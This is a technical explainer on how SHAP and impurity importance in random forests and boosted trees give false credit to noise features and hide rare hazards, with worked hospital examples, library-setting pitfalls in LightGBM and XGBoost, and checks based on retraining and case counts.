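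$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{T} G_0(T)\Bigr] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

The left side is the largest total that any permitted tree could reach, averaged over possible datasets. On the right, *d* is the maximum depth, *m* the minimum leaf size, *n* the number of cases, *p* the number of features and *C* an unspecified constant. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 10 cuts the bound by 90% at the same depth. The number of features matters much less. With 1,000 cases, doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the bound by only about 6%. If every feature has a limited number of categories, log(*p*) replaces log(*np*), which is consistent with features with few values receiving less false credit.

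The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the real ones, and the unknown constant means that nobody can use the bound to calculate the false credit in a particular forest. It also doesn't cover SHAP values. For those, Li and colleagues relied on an experiment with 1,000 simulated cases and 50 features, the first with two distinct values and the last with 51. Five features affected the outcome, always chosen from the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case. The researchers scored each importance measure by the chance that a random real feature ranks above a random noise feature. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. (Statisticians call this score the AUC.)

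For yes-or-no outcomes, SHAP scored 0.55 with a minimum leaf size of 1 and 0.68 with a minimum of 100. For continuous outcomes with very heavy noise, it scored 0.33 and 0.46, so the ranking was worse than guessing even with large leaves. On genomic measurements, where any of the 80 features could be real, the scores were 0.82 and 0.91 for yes-or-no outcomes and 0.96 and 0.97 for continuous ones.

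Li and colleagues conclude that SHAP's bias grows with the depth of the trees, but they compared two leaf sizes, and depth changed along with them. There is also reason to expect the effect to be weaker for SHAP than for impurity importance, which scored only 0.12 in the first of these tests. A split never increases the variance in the training data, so the impurity importance of a noise feature can only build up. SHAP values can be positive or negative, so chance contributions from different trees partly cancel. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, points out that a closely related measure can also take either sign.

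*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) shows that the upward bias of impurity importance on training data depends on how many splits use the feature. A noise feature chosen for many splits by chance therefore has its importance inflated more than one chosen for few. The derivation treats the splits as fixed in advance, but ordinary trees choose their splits using the same outcomes, which should make the inflation worse.

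### How noise lowers a real feature's rank

A noise feature can rise above a real one in the importance ranking even if the real feature's attributions stay the same. If the report gives importances as shares of a total, any importance wrongly assigned to noise features also reduces the real features' shares.

Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, measured this with XGBoost models trained on up to 5,000 cases. Three continuous features were pure noise, and three features with fewer distinct values determined the outcome. The table shows the average SHAP shares over 2,000 repetitions with 5,000 cases:

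| Feature | Less noise in the outcome | More noise in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Main real feature | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| First weak real feature | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Second weak real feature | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Each noise feature | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With more noise, the second weak feature scored 0.115 and the noise features about 0.106. In a single dataset, a noise feature could easily score higher than that weak feature.

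Dunn and colleagues overstate the damage by comparing the main feature's share of SHAP importance with a true value of 0.8. That 0.8 is a share of the explained variance, which squares each effect, while SHAP importance averages absolute values. If a model had learned the rule exactly, the main feature's share under the interventional formula would be about 0.68. The share fell from 0.68 to 0.53 mostly because 0.20 of the importance went to the three noise features. The researchers work for the company behind Optimal Trees, the method that did best in their comparison, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

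Loecher ran a similar test with much less data, using random forests trained on 120 cases. One feature was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature affected the outcome, yet the features with more values got higher global SHAP importance. In the other version, only the two-category feature mattered, raising the chance of the event from 35% to 65%. The four noise features still got inflated scores, which distorted the ranking.

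These results come from simulations, where the researchers know which features are real. In an actual dataset, they can only infer that a feature has received false credit, and one way to test this is to remove the feature and retrain the model. Adler and Painsky tried this on 32,769 records of employees' requests for access to company resources. The resource ID, with 7,518 different values, got high importance in LightGBM, CatBoost and a standard boosting model. LightGBM and the standard model predicted new cases better without it, while the result for CatBoost was unclear. However, removing a real feature may also make predictions only slightly worse if another column carries the same information.

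### In-sample and out-of-sample attributions

An attribution is in-sample if the model was trained on the case being explained, and out-of-sample otherwise. The difference matters because a tree with small leaves fits its training cases individually. Suppose a tree splits twice on the admission number and isolates one patient who died. The explanation for that patient gives the admission number a large positive attribution, which appears to explain the death. A new patient whose number falls in the same narrow range gets a similar attribution, but it is unrelated to that patient's outcome.

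Out-of-sample SHAP values for a noise feature are usually not zero, because the model still uses the feature and the SHAP values correctly reflect that. But they do not agree between models trained on different cases, because each model has learned different chance patterns.

Loecher compared in-sample and out-of-sample attributions by splitting 240 cases into two halves and training a forest on each. Loecher then used both forests to compute attributions for the same half, so each case in it had one in-sample and one out-of-sample attribution per feature. The real feature had two values, with event chances of 25% and 75%, and the other four features were noise. The R² between the two sets of attributions, which is the share of the variation in one set that a linear fit on the other explains, was 0.91 for the real feature and between 0.004 and 0.05 for the noise features.

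That separation is unusually clean. The signal was stronger than in the 120-case test, and the real feature was the only one with two values. Attributions for a two-valued feature fall into roughly two clusters, and a line through two clusters always fits well. A two-valued noise feature could therefore get a high R² by chance, even if the two forests disagree about which value raises risk. The slope would reveal that disagreement because it would be negative.

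In a forest that Loecher trained on *Titanic* passenger records, SHAP gave false credit to passenger ID. The other features were age, sex and ticket class. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest attribution and ticket class the smallest. When Loecher shuffled the IDs, the spread of their SHAP values barely changed, which is strong evidence that the credit came from chance fits. Analysts can run the same test on any suspicious column by shuffling it, retraining and comparing its importance before and after.

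Loecher's 2020 paper first used only out-of-bag attributions, which come from trees that had not seen the passenger. This reduced the ID's importance but did not remove it, because chance attributions add to global importance whether they are positive or negative. Loecher then multiplied each out-of-bag attribution by the outcome, 1 or 0, before averaging, and the ID's importance disappeared. For a noise feature, the attributions of cases with outcome 1 are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average out. The result measures how well a feature's attributions match actual outcomes, not how much the model uses the feature.

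### Running the check

The whole check needs two extra models and a few lines of code:

1. Compare the model's performance on training cases and held-out cases. For a random forest, the out-of-bag error can stand in for held-out performance, and a large gap is normal if the leaves hold single cases. If held-out performance is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the attributions are no guide to the world.
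2. Divide the cases at random into two halves, A and B, and train a model on each with the same settings. Keep all the records of one patient or machine in the same half.
3. Explain the cases in B with both models, using the same background data. The model trained on B gives the in-sample attributions, and the model trained on A gives the out-of-sample ones.
4. For each feature, plot the out-of-sample attributions against the in-sample ones, fit a line through zero, and record its slope and R².
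5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two slopes.

The slope for feature *j* is

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_k \phi_j^{\text{in}}(x_k)\,\phi_j^{\text{out}}(x_k)}{\sum_k \phi_j^{\text{in}}(x_k)^2}$$

where the sums run over the explained cases. A slope near 1 with a high R² means that both models learned much the same effect. A slope near zero means that the effect in one model did not recur in the other. Loecher gives no cut-off between the two, and any fixed threshold would depend on the amount of data.

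For a random forest, the analyst can avoid training extra models by computing SHAP values tree by tree and averaging them twice for each case, once over the trees trained on that case and once over the trees that were not. Loecher found that this method removed about as much false credit as training two forests.

A low slope is weaker evidence than a high one. Each model in the two-half version has only half the data, so a real but rare effect may be too weak for either model to learn reliably. Squaring the attributions also gives the large ones most of the weight. In the invented population of 20,000 patients, the 200 on the drug account for 99% of the denominator in the drug's slope. This helps here because the slope then tests the hazard itself, but in a hospital with only three patients on the drug, the slope would depend on those three.

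A high slope shows only that a pattern recurs within one dataset. If the hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients, the model trained on each half will associate the drug with death, and the two models' attributions will agree whether or not the drug is harmful.

When a feature fails the check, the simplest remedy is to drop it if it is only an identifier, or to retrain with larger leaves. Adler and Painsky instead changed boosting to select the feature for each split by cross-validation, testing candidate splits on cases not used to find them. In the 6,000-case simulation, their method gave the real feature 99.5% of the impurity importance, compared with 42% in LightGBM. Its accuracy on ten real datasets was mostly similar to that of the standard libraries.

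### Shrunken SHAP values

Loecher also corrects the attributions by multiplying each in-sample attribution by its feature's slope. The resulting shrunken SHAP value is almost unchanged for a feature that passes the check and close to zero for one that fails.

Suppose a prediction is 0.30 above the baseline. An admission number gets 0.10 of this and blood pressure gets 0.20, and their slopes are 0.1 and 0.9. The shrunken values are 0.01 and 0.18. They add up to 0.19, so the explanation no longer accounts for the whole prediction. To restore the total, Loecher's optional last step multiplies every value by

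$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_j \phi_j}{\sum_j \beta_j\,\phi_j} = \frac{0.30}{0.19} \approx 1.58$$

| Feature | Raw | Slope | Shrunken | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission number | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.284 |
| Total | 0.30 | | 0.190 | 0.300 |

Blood pressure ends up with 0.284, 42% more than its raw value, although its slope was below 1. Rescaling moved the credit from the admission number to blood pressure. But the model did raise this patient's prediction because of the admission number, so the rescaled explanation is wrong about the model. Nothing in the data supports giving blood pressure the extra credit, either.

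The rescaling step can go badly wrong when attributions have opposite signs. Suppose the admission number gets +0.20 and blood pressure −0.18, with the same slopes as before. The shrunken values are +0.02 and −0.162. The raw values add up to +0.02 and the shrunken ones to −0.142, so the multiplier is about −0.14. Multiplying blood pressure's −0.162 by this gives +0.023, so the explanation now shows blood pressure raising the risk instead of lowering it.

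Loecher developed the method mainly for global rankings, where the rescaling is unnecessary. In the *Titanic* example, shrinking and rescaling produced a more plausible explanation for passenger 42, in which the ID contributed very little. For a single case, though, showing the raw values next to the slopes is safer. In the first example, a reader would then see that 0.10 of the prediction came from a feature whose effect mostly did not recur.

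### Two tests with different winners

Loecher compared the methods on Li and colleagues' 50-feature task. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, repeated the comparison while testing a method that puts a range around each attribution. The two papers disagree about shrinking:

| | Loecher (2023) | Zhu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
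| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Minimum leaf size | 1 | 5, 10 or 20, chosen by tuning |
| Repetitions | 100 | 5 |

Shrinking was the best of the three methods in the first test and the worst in the second. Leaf size is a likely reason. Loecher's trees could split down to single cases, which produces a lot of false credit that shrinking can remove. The general protocol of Zhu and colleagues sets a minimum leaf size of at least five, and the paper mentions no other setting for this test. Larger leaves would produce less false credit, which fits the much higher score for ordinary SHAP. Shrinking would then have less to remove, and errors in the estimated slopes may push weak real features down the ranking. That last step is a conjecture, since neither paper varied leaf size alone.

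The two "ordinary" scores may also measure different things. Loecher's ordinary values come from all the trees in the forest, so they mix in-sample and out-of-sample attributions. The 2020 paper separates them and reports 0.56 for the in-sample part, 0.66 for the mixture and 0.73 for the out-of-bag part. Zhu and colleagues define their importance scores over test cases, so their ordinary SHAP values were probably out-of-sample already. This would explain why switching to out-of-bag values improved their score by only 0.03.

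Some of the rest could be due to chance. With 5 real features and 45 noise features, a single score near 0.82 has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so an average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.05. The differences between methods are probably more precise, assuming each run used the same simulated data for all of them, but gaps of 0.03 and 0.06 are still weak evidence. With Loecher's 100 repetitions, the gap between 0.66 and 0.89 is far too large to be due to chance. The 2020 paper gives that experiment's sample size as 1,000 and the 2023 paper gives it as 2,000, yet the scores are identical for the measures they share.

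Out-of-bag attributions beat ordinary ones in both tests, so they are a reasonable default for ranking the features of a random forest. Shrinking is worth trying when the trees have very small leaves and the data include features with many values. If the shrunken and out-of-bag rankings differ, the report should show both.

### Which cases to explain

Which cases to compute SHAP values on depends on the question. Training cases are appropriate for finding out what the model has memorised. A large in-sample attribution for an ID column is useful evidence of a fault in the model, and an auditor would not want to shrink it towards zero. Training cases are also appropriate for investigating why the model gave a particular prediction for a patient in the training data.

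Held-out cases are better for describing how the model will treat new patients, and for any claim about the world. If there are too few cases to set some aside, cross-validation can provide out-of-sample attributions for all of them. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for a model that predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. The researchers divided the agents' recorded runs into groups and computed the attributions for each group from a model trained on the others. They note that attributions from a model trained on all the runs could partly reflect memorisation.

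With five groups, this method produces attributions from five different models, each with its own baseline, and none of them is the final model that people will use. The results are suitable for a global ranking or a beeswarm plot, but an explanation of one decision has to come from the model that made it.

### Features the model never used

The check can expose false credit but not missing credit. If neither model splits on a feature, its attributions are zero for every case, both in-sample and out-of-sample. The two sets agree perfectly, but the slope is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Software may report this as an error, a blank or a zero, and a reader could take any of these to mean that the feature was tested and found irrelevant.

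Using larger leaves to reduce overfitting can create this situation, as it did in the hospital with three patients on the drug. Li and colleagues expect noise features to have very little impurity importance once the minimum leaf size exceeds the square root of the number of cases. For 1,000 patients from the invented population, that means at least 32 patients per leaf, but only ten of the 1,000 take the drug, so a tree can't put them in a leaf of their own.

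## Checking how many cases stand behind a feature value

Rare hazards tend to get small attributions. Global importance averages over everyone, so a hazard that few people face scores low even if the model has learned it perfectly. The training data may also contain too few exposed cases for the model to learn the hazard at all. A better summary fixes the averaging problem, but a hazard the model never learned requires a different model or more data.

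### How averaging hides a rare hazard

Suppose a yes/no feature adds *b* to the predicted risk, whatever the other features are, and a share *p* of cases has it. By the same arithmetic as for the two patients earlier, a case with the feature gets an attribution of *b*(1 − *p*) and a case without it gets −*bp*. If the background data contain the same share *p*, the average absolute attribution is

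$$I = p \cdot b(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot bp = 2bp(1-p)$$

In the invented population of 20,000 patients, the drug's score is 2 × 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and age's score is 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Age's bar is two and a half times as long as the drug's, although the drug's effect is ten times as large. No drug taken by 1% of patients could match age's score here, because even one that raised the risk from 0 to 1 would score only 0.0198.

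A planner who wants to reduce the total number of events might reasonably follow this ranking and start with age, since being over 70 accounts for 500 events in this population and the drug for only 100. But global importance doesn't reliably measure a feature's contribution to that total either, because the formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. If 99% of patients took the drug, it would cause 9,900 events and still score 0.0099, because nearly all of its effect would be in the baseline.

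Squaring the attributions before averaging gives *b*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0025 for the drug and 0.0006 for age. These values equal the variance reductions that made the tree split on the drug first. The usual SHAP bar chart of the same tree, though, ranks the drug below age.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the problem as confusing the size of an effect with how common it is, and recommends summary plots because they show both. A bar chart can also work if it shows the rare group separately, which SHAP can do by drawing one set of bars per group. Among the 200 patients on the drug, the average absolute attribution is 0.495 for the drug and 0.025 for age. The background data should still come from the whole population, not just the patients on the drug.

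### When the settings keep a hazard out of the model

Now take a hospital with 1,000 patients from the same population:

| Group | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or younger, no drug | 495 | 35 |
| Over 70, no drug | 495 | 59 |
| 70 or younger, on the drug | 5 | 3 |
| Over 70, on the drug | 5 | 3 |

Six of the ten patients on the drug had the event, compared with 94 of the other 990. A doctor would notice this difference, but a boosted model with default settings may not learn it.

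LightGBM requires at least 20 training cases in each leaf by default. A split on the drug would put only ten patients on one side, so LightGBM excludes the column from training. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* gives the example of a two-valued feature in 1,000 cases, where one value has only five cases. If the minimum leaf size is ten, the library drops the feature when it builds the dataset. The same filter would remove the drug from the hospital's data, so the drug's attribution would be exactly zero for all 1,000 patients, including the six who took it and had the event.

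The filter can also mislead an analyst who is tuning settings. According to LightGBM's *Parameters*, it runs when the analyst creates the dataset object, so a later trial with a smaller minimum may still lack the drug unless the analyst rebuilds the dataset or turns the filter off.

More data helps only if the minimum leaf size doesn't grow with it. LightGBM's documentation describes a minimum of hundreds or thousands as enough to prevent overfitting on a large dataset. But with the full 20,000 patients and a minimum of 300, the model would again be unable to split on the drug, because only 200 people take it, even though there were 119 events among them.

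The attribution can also depend on how the analyst codes the drug. If the drug is one of dozens of names in a single medication column, LightGBM's defaults are stricter than for a yes/no column. They require at least 100 cases per group of categories and add an extra penalty to the split. The same patients might therefore get a nonzero attribution from a yes/no column and none from a medication column.

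For continuous features, binning can keep the model from isolating a small group of cases. LightGBM and XGBoost sort the values into about 256 bins by default and place thresholds only between bins. If the bins hold roughly equal numbers of cases, each covers about 78 of 20,000 patients. If only the 20 highest readings are dangerous, they share a bin with about 58 ordinary ones, and no split on that feature can separate them.

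### XGBoost's minimum weight

XGBoost's min_child_weight setting, which defaults to 1, is a minimum sum of Hessians, according to the XGBoost parameter documentation. Many users take it for a minimum number of cases. The Hessian is the second derivative of the model's loss for one case, which measures how sharply that loss curves around the current prediction. In a regression with squared error, it equals 1, so the sum is the number of cases. In a yes/no classifier, it equals *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the current predicted risk.

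The hospital's model starts by predicting 0.10 for every patient, so each has a weight of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The ten patients on the drug have a total weight of 0.9, which is below the minimum of 1, so the first tree can't give them a leaf of their own.

The rule excludes the best split available. In XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, each group of patients has a score *s*. The gain from a split depends on how far the scores of the two new groups, *s*₁ and *s*₂, together exceed the score *s*₀ of the undivided group:

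$$s = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 - s_0}{2} - \gamma$$

*G* is the sum of predicted minus actual outcomes in the group, and *H* is the group's summed weight. λ is a penalty on large leaf values (1 by default), and γ is a penalty for each extra leaf (0 by default). For the ten patients on the drug, *G* is 1 − 6 = −5. The drug split would have a gain of 6.7, compared with 3.1 for the age split, but XGBoost allows only the age split.

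The rarer the event, the more cases XGBoost needs. The last column assumes that 1% of patients take the drug:

| Event rate | Weight per patient | Smallest group the first tree can isolate | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 102 | 10,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 1,002 | 100,200 |

For rare events, a minimum of 1 means roughly that a group's predicted number of events must be at least one, regardless of how many actually happened. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients die, and 50 of those deaths are among the 90 patients taking some drug. Although the drug group accounts for half of all deaths, its weight is only 90 × 0.0099 = 0.89, so XGBoost's first tree can't isolate it.

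LightGBM would allow that split, because 90 patients is well above its default minimum of 20 and its default minimum for the summed weight is only 0.001. With 15 patients on a drug and a 10% event rate, XGBoost would allow the split, because the group's summed weight of 1.35 is above its default minimum of 1, but LightGBM would reject the group as too small. Two analysts who use different libraries with default settings can therefore disagree about whether a drug has any attribution.

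### Why later trees may or may not find the drug

XGBoost recalculates the weights for each new tree from the latest predictions. The ten patients in the hospital reach a total weight of 1 only if their predicted risks rise from 10% to about 11.3% on average.

If age is the only other feature, that never happens. The model raises its prediction for the five older patients towards 12.4% and lowers it for the five younger ones towards 7.6%. The ten patients' total weight therefore stays at about 0.9 however many trees the model adds, and the drug's attribution remains zero for everyone.

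If the data have more columns, the model may split on the drug in a later tree. When drug users are also sicker in other recorded ways, those features raise their predictions, which makes a drug split possible. Overfitting can have the same effect. The earlier trees have not fit the six events among drug users, so later trees may fit some of them by splitting on height or admission number, raising those patients' predictions until a drug split becomes possible. By then, the model has already assigned some of the drug's effect to other columns, so the drug's attribution may understate its effect.

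Whether the first tree can use the drug also depends on the version of XGBoost. Since version 3.0, released in February 2025, the starting prediction for a yes/no outcome has been the average outcome, a change listed in the notes on the page XGBoost's *3.0.3 Patch Release (Jul 30 2025)* (2025). Version 2 used a different estimate. According to an answer on the programming page *How does XGBoost calculate base_score?*, it took one approximate step from 0.5 towards the average. The formula given there reproduces the starting value of 0.262 that a user got from data with a 24.1% event rate. For the hospital, it gives the following:

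| Starting prediction | When it applies | Total weight of the ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | Version 3.0 onwards | 0.90 |
| 0.168 | Version 2 | 1.40 |
| 0.500 | Analyst fixes it at 0.5 | 2.50 |

Upgrading the software could therefore turn a large attribution for the drug into an exact zero, even with the same data and settings. XGBoost's *Intercept* shows how to set the starting value by hand and read the one the library sets automatically. A report that discusses a rare feature should give the starting value and the software version.

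Analysts also change the weights when events are rare. XGBoost has a setting that multiplies the weight of cases with the event, typically by the ratio of non-events to events. The extra weight can help a small group with many events pass the minimum. According to LightGBM's documentation, its equivalent setting gives poor estimates of individual probabilities, so attributions from such a model shouldn't be read as percentage points of actual risk.

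### How the penalty shrinks small groups

If the analyst lowers the minimum weight to 0.5, the drug split becomes available, but the penalty λ still reduces its effect. XGBoost calculates a leaf's value as

$$w = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

For the ten patients, this is 5 / (0.9 + 1) = 2.63 in log-odds. Without the penalty it would be 5 / 0.9 = 5.56, so the penalty removes more than half. The model then multiplies the result by the default learning rate of 0.3, so the first tree raises the patients' predicted risk from 10% to about 20%, although 60% of them had the event.

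If each later tree isolates the same ten patients and nothing else changes their predictions, their predicted risk reaches 35% after three trees and 55% after ten. If training stops when the error on held-out patients stops falling, it may end before the model has learned the full effect, because ten patients in a thousand have little influence on that error.

The penalty keeps a share *H*/(*H* + λ) of the original leaf value. With λ = 1 and everyone at the starting prediction, the shares are:

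| Event rate | Patients in the leaf | Summed weight | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 10% | 200 | 18.0 | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1% | 200 | 1.98 | 66% |

A rare hazard can therefore have an attribution that is too small but not zero. This is harder to notice than a zero, because the feature still appears in the plot with the right sign.

### Large attributions from a handful of cases

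All these barriers exist for a good reason, which is that small leaves are unreliable. Suppose a tree has no minimum leaf size and the hospital has only 300 patients, three of them on the drug. If the tree gives those three a leaf of their own, its value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With the true average risk of 0.595 for patients on the drug and 0.095 for everyone else, the possible results are:

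| Events among the three | Chance | Drug attribution for a patient on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | −0.09 |
| 1 | 29% | +0.24 |
| 2 | 43% | +0.57 |
| 3 | 21% | +0.90 |

The true value is +0.495. The drug would look protective in one in 15 such hospitals and almost certain to cause the event in one in five. A harmless drug with three users would get a value of +0.24 or more in 26% of hospitals.

These errors carry over into the SHAP values. Zhu and colleagues show that each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the tree's leaf values, with weights that don't depend on those values. An error of 0.2 in a leaf's value therefore changes each SHAP value by 0.2 times that leaf's weight. One more patient would change a leaf with two events in three cases from 0.67 to either 0.50 or 0.75, but would change a leaf with 200 events in 300 cases by about 0.002 at most.

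Such accidents can produce larger values when the outcome is rare. If a feature is unrelated to an outcome with a 1% event rate, a group of 20 patients with that feature will have two or more events only 1.7% of the time. But a dataset with 50 independent yes/no columns, each with 20 exposed patients, has a 57% chance of containing at least one column with that many events. LightGBM allows a leaf of 20 and has no penalty λ by default, so a leaf with two events among 20 patients would have a value of 9.1 in log-odds before the learning rate. With XGBoost's default penalty, the value would be 1.5, if XGBoost allowed the leaf at all.

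As further protection, XGBoost can cap the output of each leaf, which its documentation recommends trying when the outcome is extremely imbalanced. LightGBM can pull the value of a small leaf towards that of its parent node. With this smoothing set to 10, the value of a leaf with three cases becomes a weighted average, with 23% of the weight on its own value and 77% on its parent's. In a leaf with 200 cases, its own value gets 95% of the weight. If the three-case leaf had a value of 0.67 and its parent 0.10, the smoothed value would be 0.23.

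These settings shrink the attribution of a real hazard as much as that of a chance one, because the algorithm treats three patients with two events the same way in either case. For safety work, it's reasonable to train one model with strong protection against overfitting and another with weak protection, then compare the attributions of rare features. A feature that gets a large attribution only in the weakly protected model needs more data or outside evidence before anyone draws a conclusion.

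Controlled experiments on rare features are scarce. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, list a lack of training examples and imbalance among the reasons importance scores can't be trusted. They generated 24 datasets of 1,000 cases with two features each, and randomly flipped none, a quarter or half of the outcomes. The noise lowered the importance of both features under every explanation method they tested, including TreeSHAP. This suggests a noisy outcome can also make a real effect look small.

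However, the study reports no separate result for imbalance, and its benchmark is doubtful where the data are noisy. The benchmark sets each feature's true importance in proportion to the share of flipped outcomes. When half are flipped, the outcomes no longer depend on the features, so the true importance should be zero. In one of those datasets, one feature still received 100% of the importance in a small decision tree, because the tree's importance scores must add up to 1 even when there is nothing to learn.

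### Values outside the range of the data

A tree's outermost leaf has no outer edge, so it also covers values far beyond anything in the training data. Take a model that predicts machine failures from temperature alone, trained on 2,000 machines that all ran at 90 °C or below:

| Temperature | Training machines | Failures | Failure rate | Temperature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 °C | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | −0.01 |
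| 60 to 85 °C | 480 | 24 | 5% | +0.02 |
| 85 to 90 °C | 20 | 6 | 30% | +0.27 |
| Above 90 °C | 0 | 0 | unknown | +0.27 |

A machine at 140 °C lands in the same leaf as one at 86 °C, so both get the same prediction and the same attribution. On a plot of attribution against temperature, the line is flat from 85 °C onwards. It is flat because the model had too little data above that temperature, but an engineer could easily read it as evidence that extra heat does no more harm.

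The +0.27 is uncertain. With six failures among 20 machines, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 54%, which corresponds to attributions from about +0.09 to +0.51. The training data include only those 20 machines between 85 and 90 °C and none hotter, but machines in both ranges get the same attribution of +0.27.

Gaps inside the range cause a similar problem. If the training data include machines at 70 °C and 80 °C but none in between, a tree that splits there usually puts the threshold at the midpoint, 75 °C. The attribution then jumps between 74 °C and 76 °C, although the data give no evidence that anything changes at 75 °C.

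LightGBM can fit a straight line inside each leaf instead of a constant. Such a model can continue a trend past the last data point, but the trend may be wrong there too. LightGBM's built-in SHAP calculation doesn't support these trees.

### Counting the cases

The simplest check is a table of cases and events for each feature value, next to the number of events the model predicts. For the hospital with 1,000 patients, a fully trained XGBoost model that could use only age would give:

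| Feature value | Patients | Actual events | Predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Not on the drug | 990 | 94 | 99 |
| Over 70 | 500 | 62 | 62 |
| 70 or younger | 500 | 38 | 38 |

The drug's attribution is zero in this model, but the first row shows that the drug is in fact associated with the outcome. If these patients had a 10% risk, a group of ten would have six or more events only about once in 7,000 times. An analyst who looks at many rare groups should expect a few smaller discrepancies by chance. This comparison is best made on held-out cases, if there are enough, because an overfitted model can match the training events while attributing them to the wrong features.

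If none of the *n* people in a group has the event, the 95% upper limit for the group's risk is roughly 3/*n*. For 50 exposed patients, that limit is about 6%. If the average risk is 1%, these patients' risk could still be six times the average, so a small or negative attribution for the group doesn't show that the exposure is safe.

Next, the analyst counts how many training cases share a leaf with the case being explained in each tree. LightGBM, XGBoost and scikit-learn all have functions that list the leaf each case reaches in every tree, and the analyst runs one of these on both the training data and the case being explained. If many of the shared leaves hold only a few training cases, the explanation rests on thin data. XGBoost's tree listings also include a number called "cover", but for a classifier this is the summed weight rather than a count, so ten patients can appear as 0.9.

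A large leaf can also be misleading. In the age-only model, a patient of 75 on the drug lands in a leaf with 500 training cases, but only five of them take the drug. For each feature that matters to the question, the analyst should therefore also count how many cases in the leaf share the patient's value. Even then, two values can each be common but never occur together.

For continuous features, a plot of attribution against feature value should have a histogram of the training cases underneath. Both should cover the full range of values the model will be given in use, even where the histogram is empty. A flat stretch above an empty part of the histogram reflects the nearest leaf, and a steep jump above a few cases may be due to chance. When the outcome is rare, it helps to mark the events as well as the cases, since 500 cases with only one event provide little information about a hazard.

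The analyst should report a rare feature's attribution within the exposed group, with the counts of patients and events. For the full population, that could read: "Among the 200 patients on the drug, 119 of whom had the event, the drug's average attribution was +0.495. Across all 20,000 patients, its global importance was 0.0099." For the 1,000-patient hospital, it could read: "Ten patients took the drug and six of them had the event. The model never split on the drug, so its attribution of zero is not evidence of safety."

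## Testing whether attributions survive retraining

An attribution can rest on hundreds of cases and still depend on which of several equally good models the training happened to produce. The risk is greatest when two columns carry nearly the same information. Suppose the records of the 20,000 invented patients list the rare drug twice, in the prescriptions and in the pharmacy's log, and the two columns agree for every patient. A model can then use either column or both. For a patient on the drug, the SHAP values are:

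| Model | Prescription | Pharmacy log |
|---|---|---|
| Splits only on the prescription | +0.495 | 0 |
| Splits only on the pharmacy log | 0 | +0.495 |
| Half the trees use each column | +0.2475 | +0.2475 |

All three models predict the same risk for every patient in the records, so the analyst can't use test scores to choose between them. In the third model, each column's SHAP values show half of the drug's effect. If ten columns overlapped like this, each might get only about 0.05. The values in each row still add up to +0.495, so the analyst can recover the full effect by adding the SHAP values of related columns for each patient. The analyst has to add them before taking absolute values, or opposite signs will no longer cancel.

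In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a short proof that no ranking of such features can agree with every model's attributions, stay the same for all models and avoid ties all at once. If one model gives the prescription more credit and another gives the log more, a ranking that stays the same for both has to contradict one of them or declare a tie.

The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The ranking of a correlated pair is "literally a coin flip", as they put it, only if nothing in the data or the algorithm favours either feature. In their own simulation, retraining reversed correlated pairs only 16% to 19% of the time, probably because chance differences within a sample favour the same feature in most models.

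### Retraining on resampled data

The most direct test is to retrain the model many times and see how much the attributions change. Changing only the random seed shows how much they vary because of randomness in the algorithm. If each model is instead trained on a new bootstrap sample, the variation also reflects which cases happened to be in the data.

Retraining an XGBoost model with a new seed normally changes nothing, because by default XGBoost uses every row and every column for every tree. Caraker and colleagues give a short code recipe that trains 25 XGBoost classifiers with different seeds and otherwise default settings. Anyone who copies it will probably get 25 identical models and conclude that the attributions are perfectly stable. To get models that differ, the analyst has to turn on row or column sampling, or train on bootstrap samples.

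A bootstrap test goes like this:

1. Set aside the cases to explain, a fixed background dataset and any validation cases used to decide when training stops. If the validation cases come out of the bootstrap sample instead, copies of one patient can land on both sides.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample from the remaining cases, keeping all the records of one patient or machine together.
3. Train a model with the original settings and explain the same cases as before.
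4. Record each feature's value, its rank and whether the value is exactly zero.
5. Repeat, then report the median and range for each feature.

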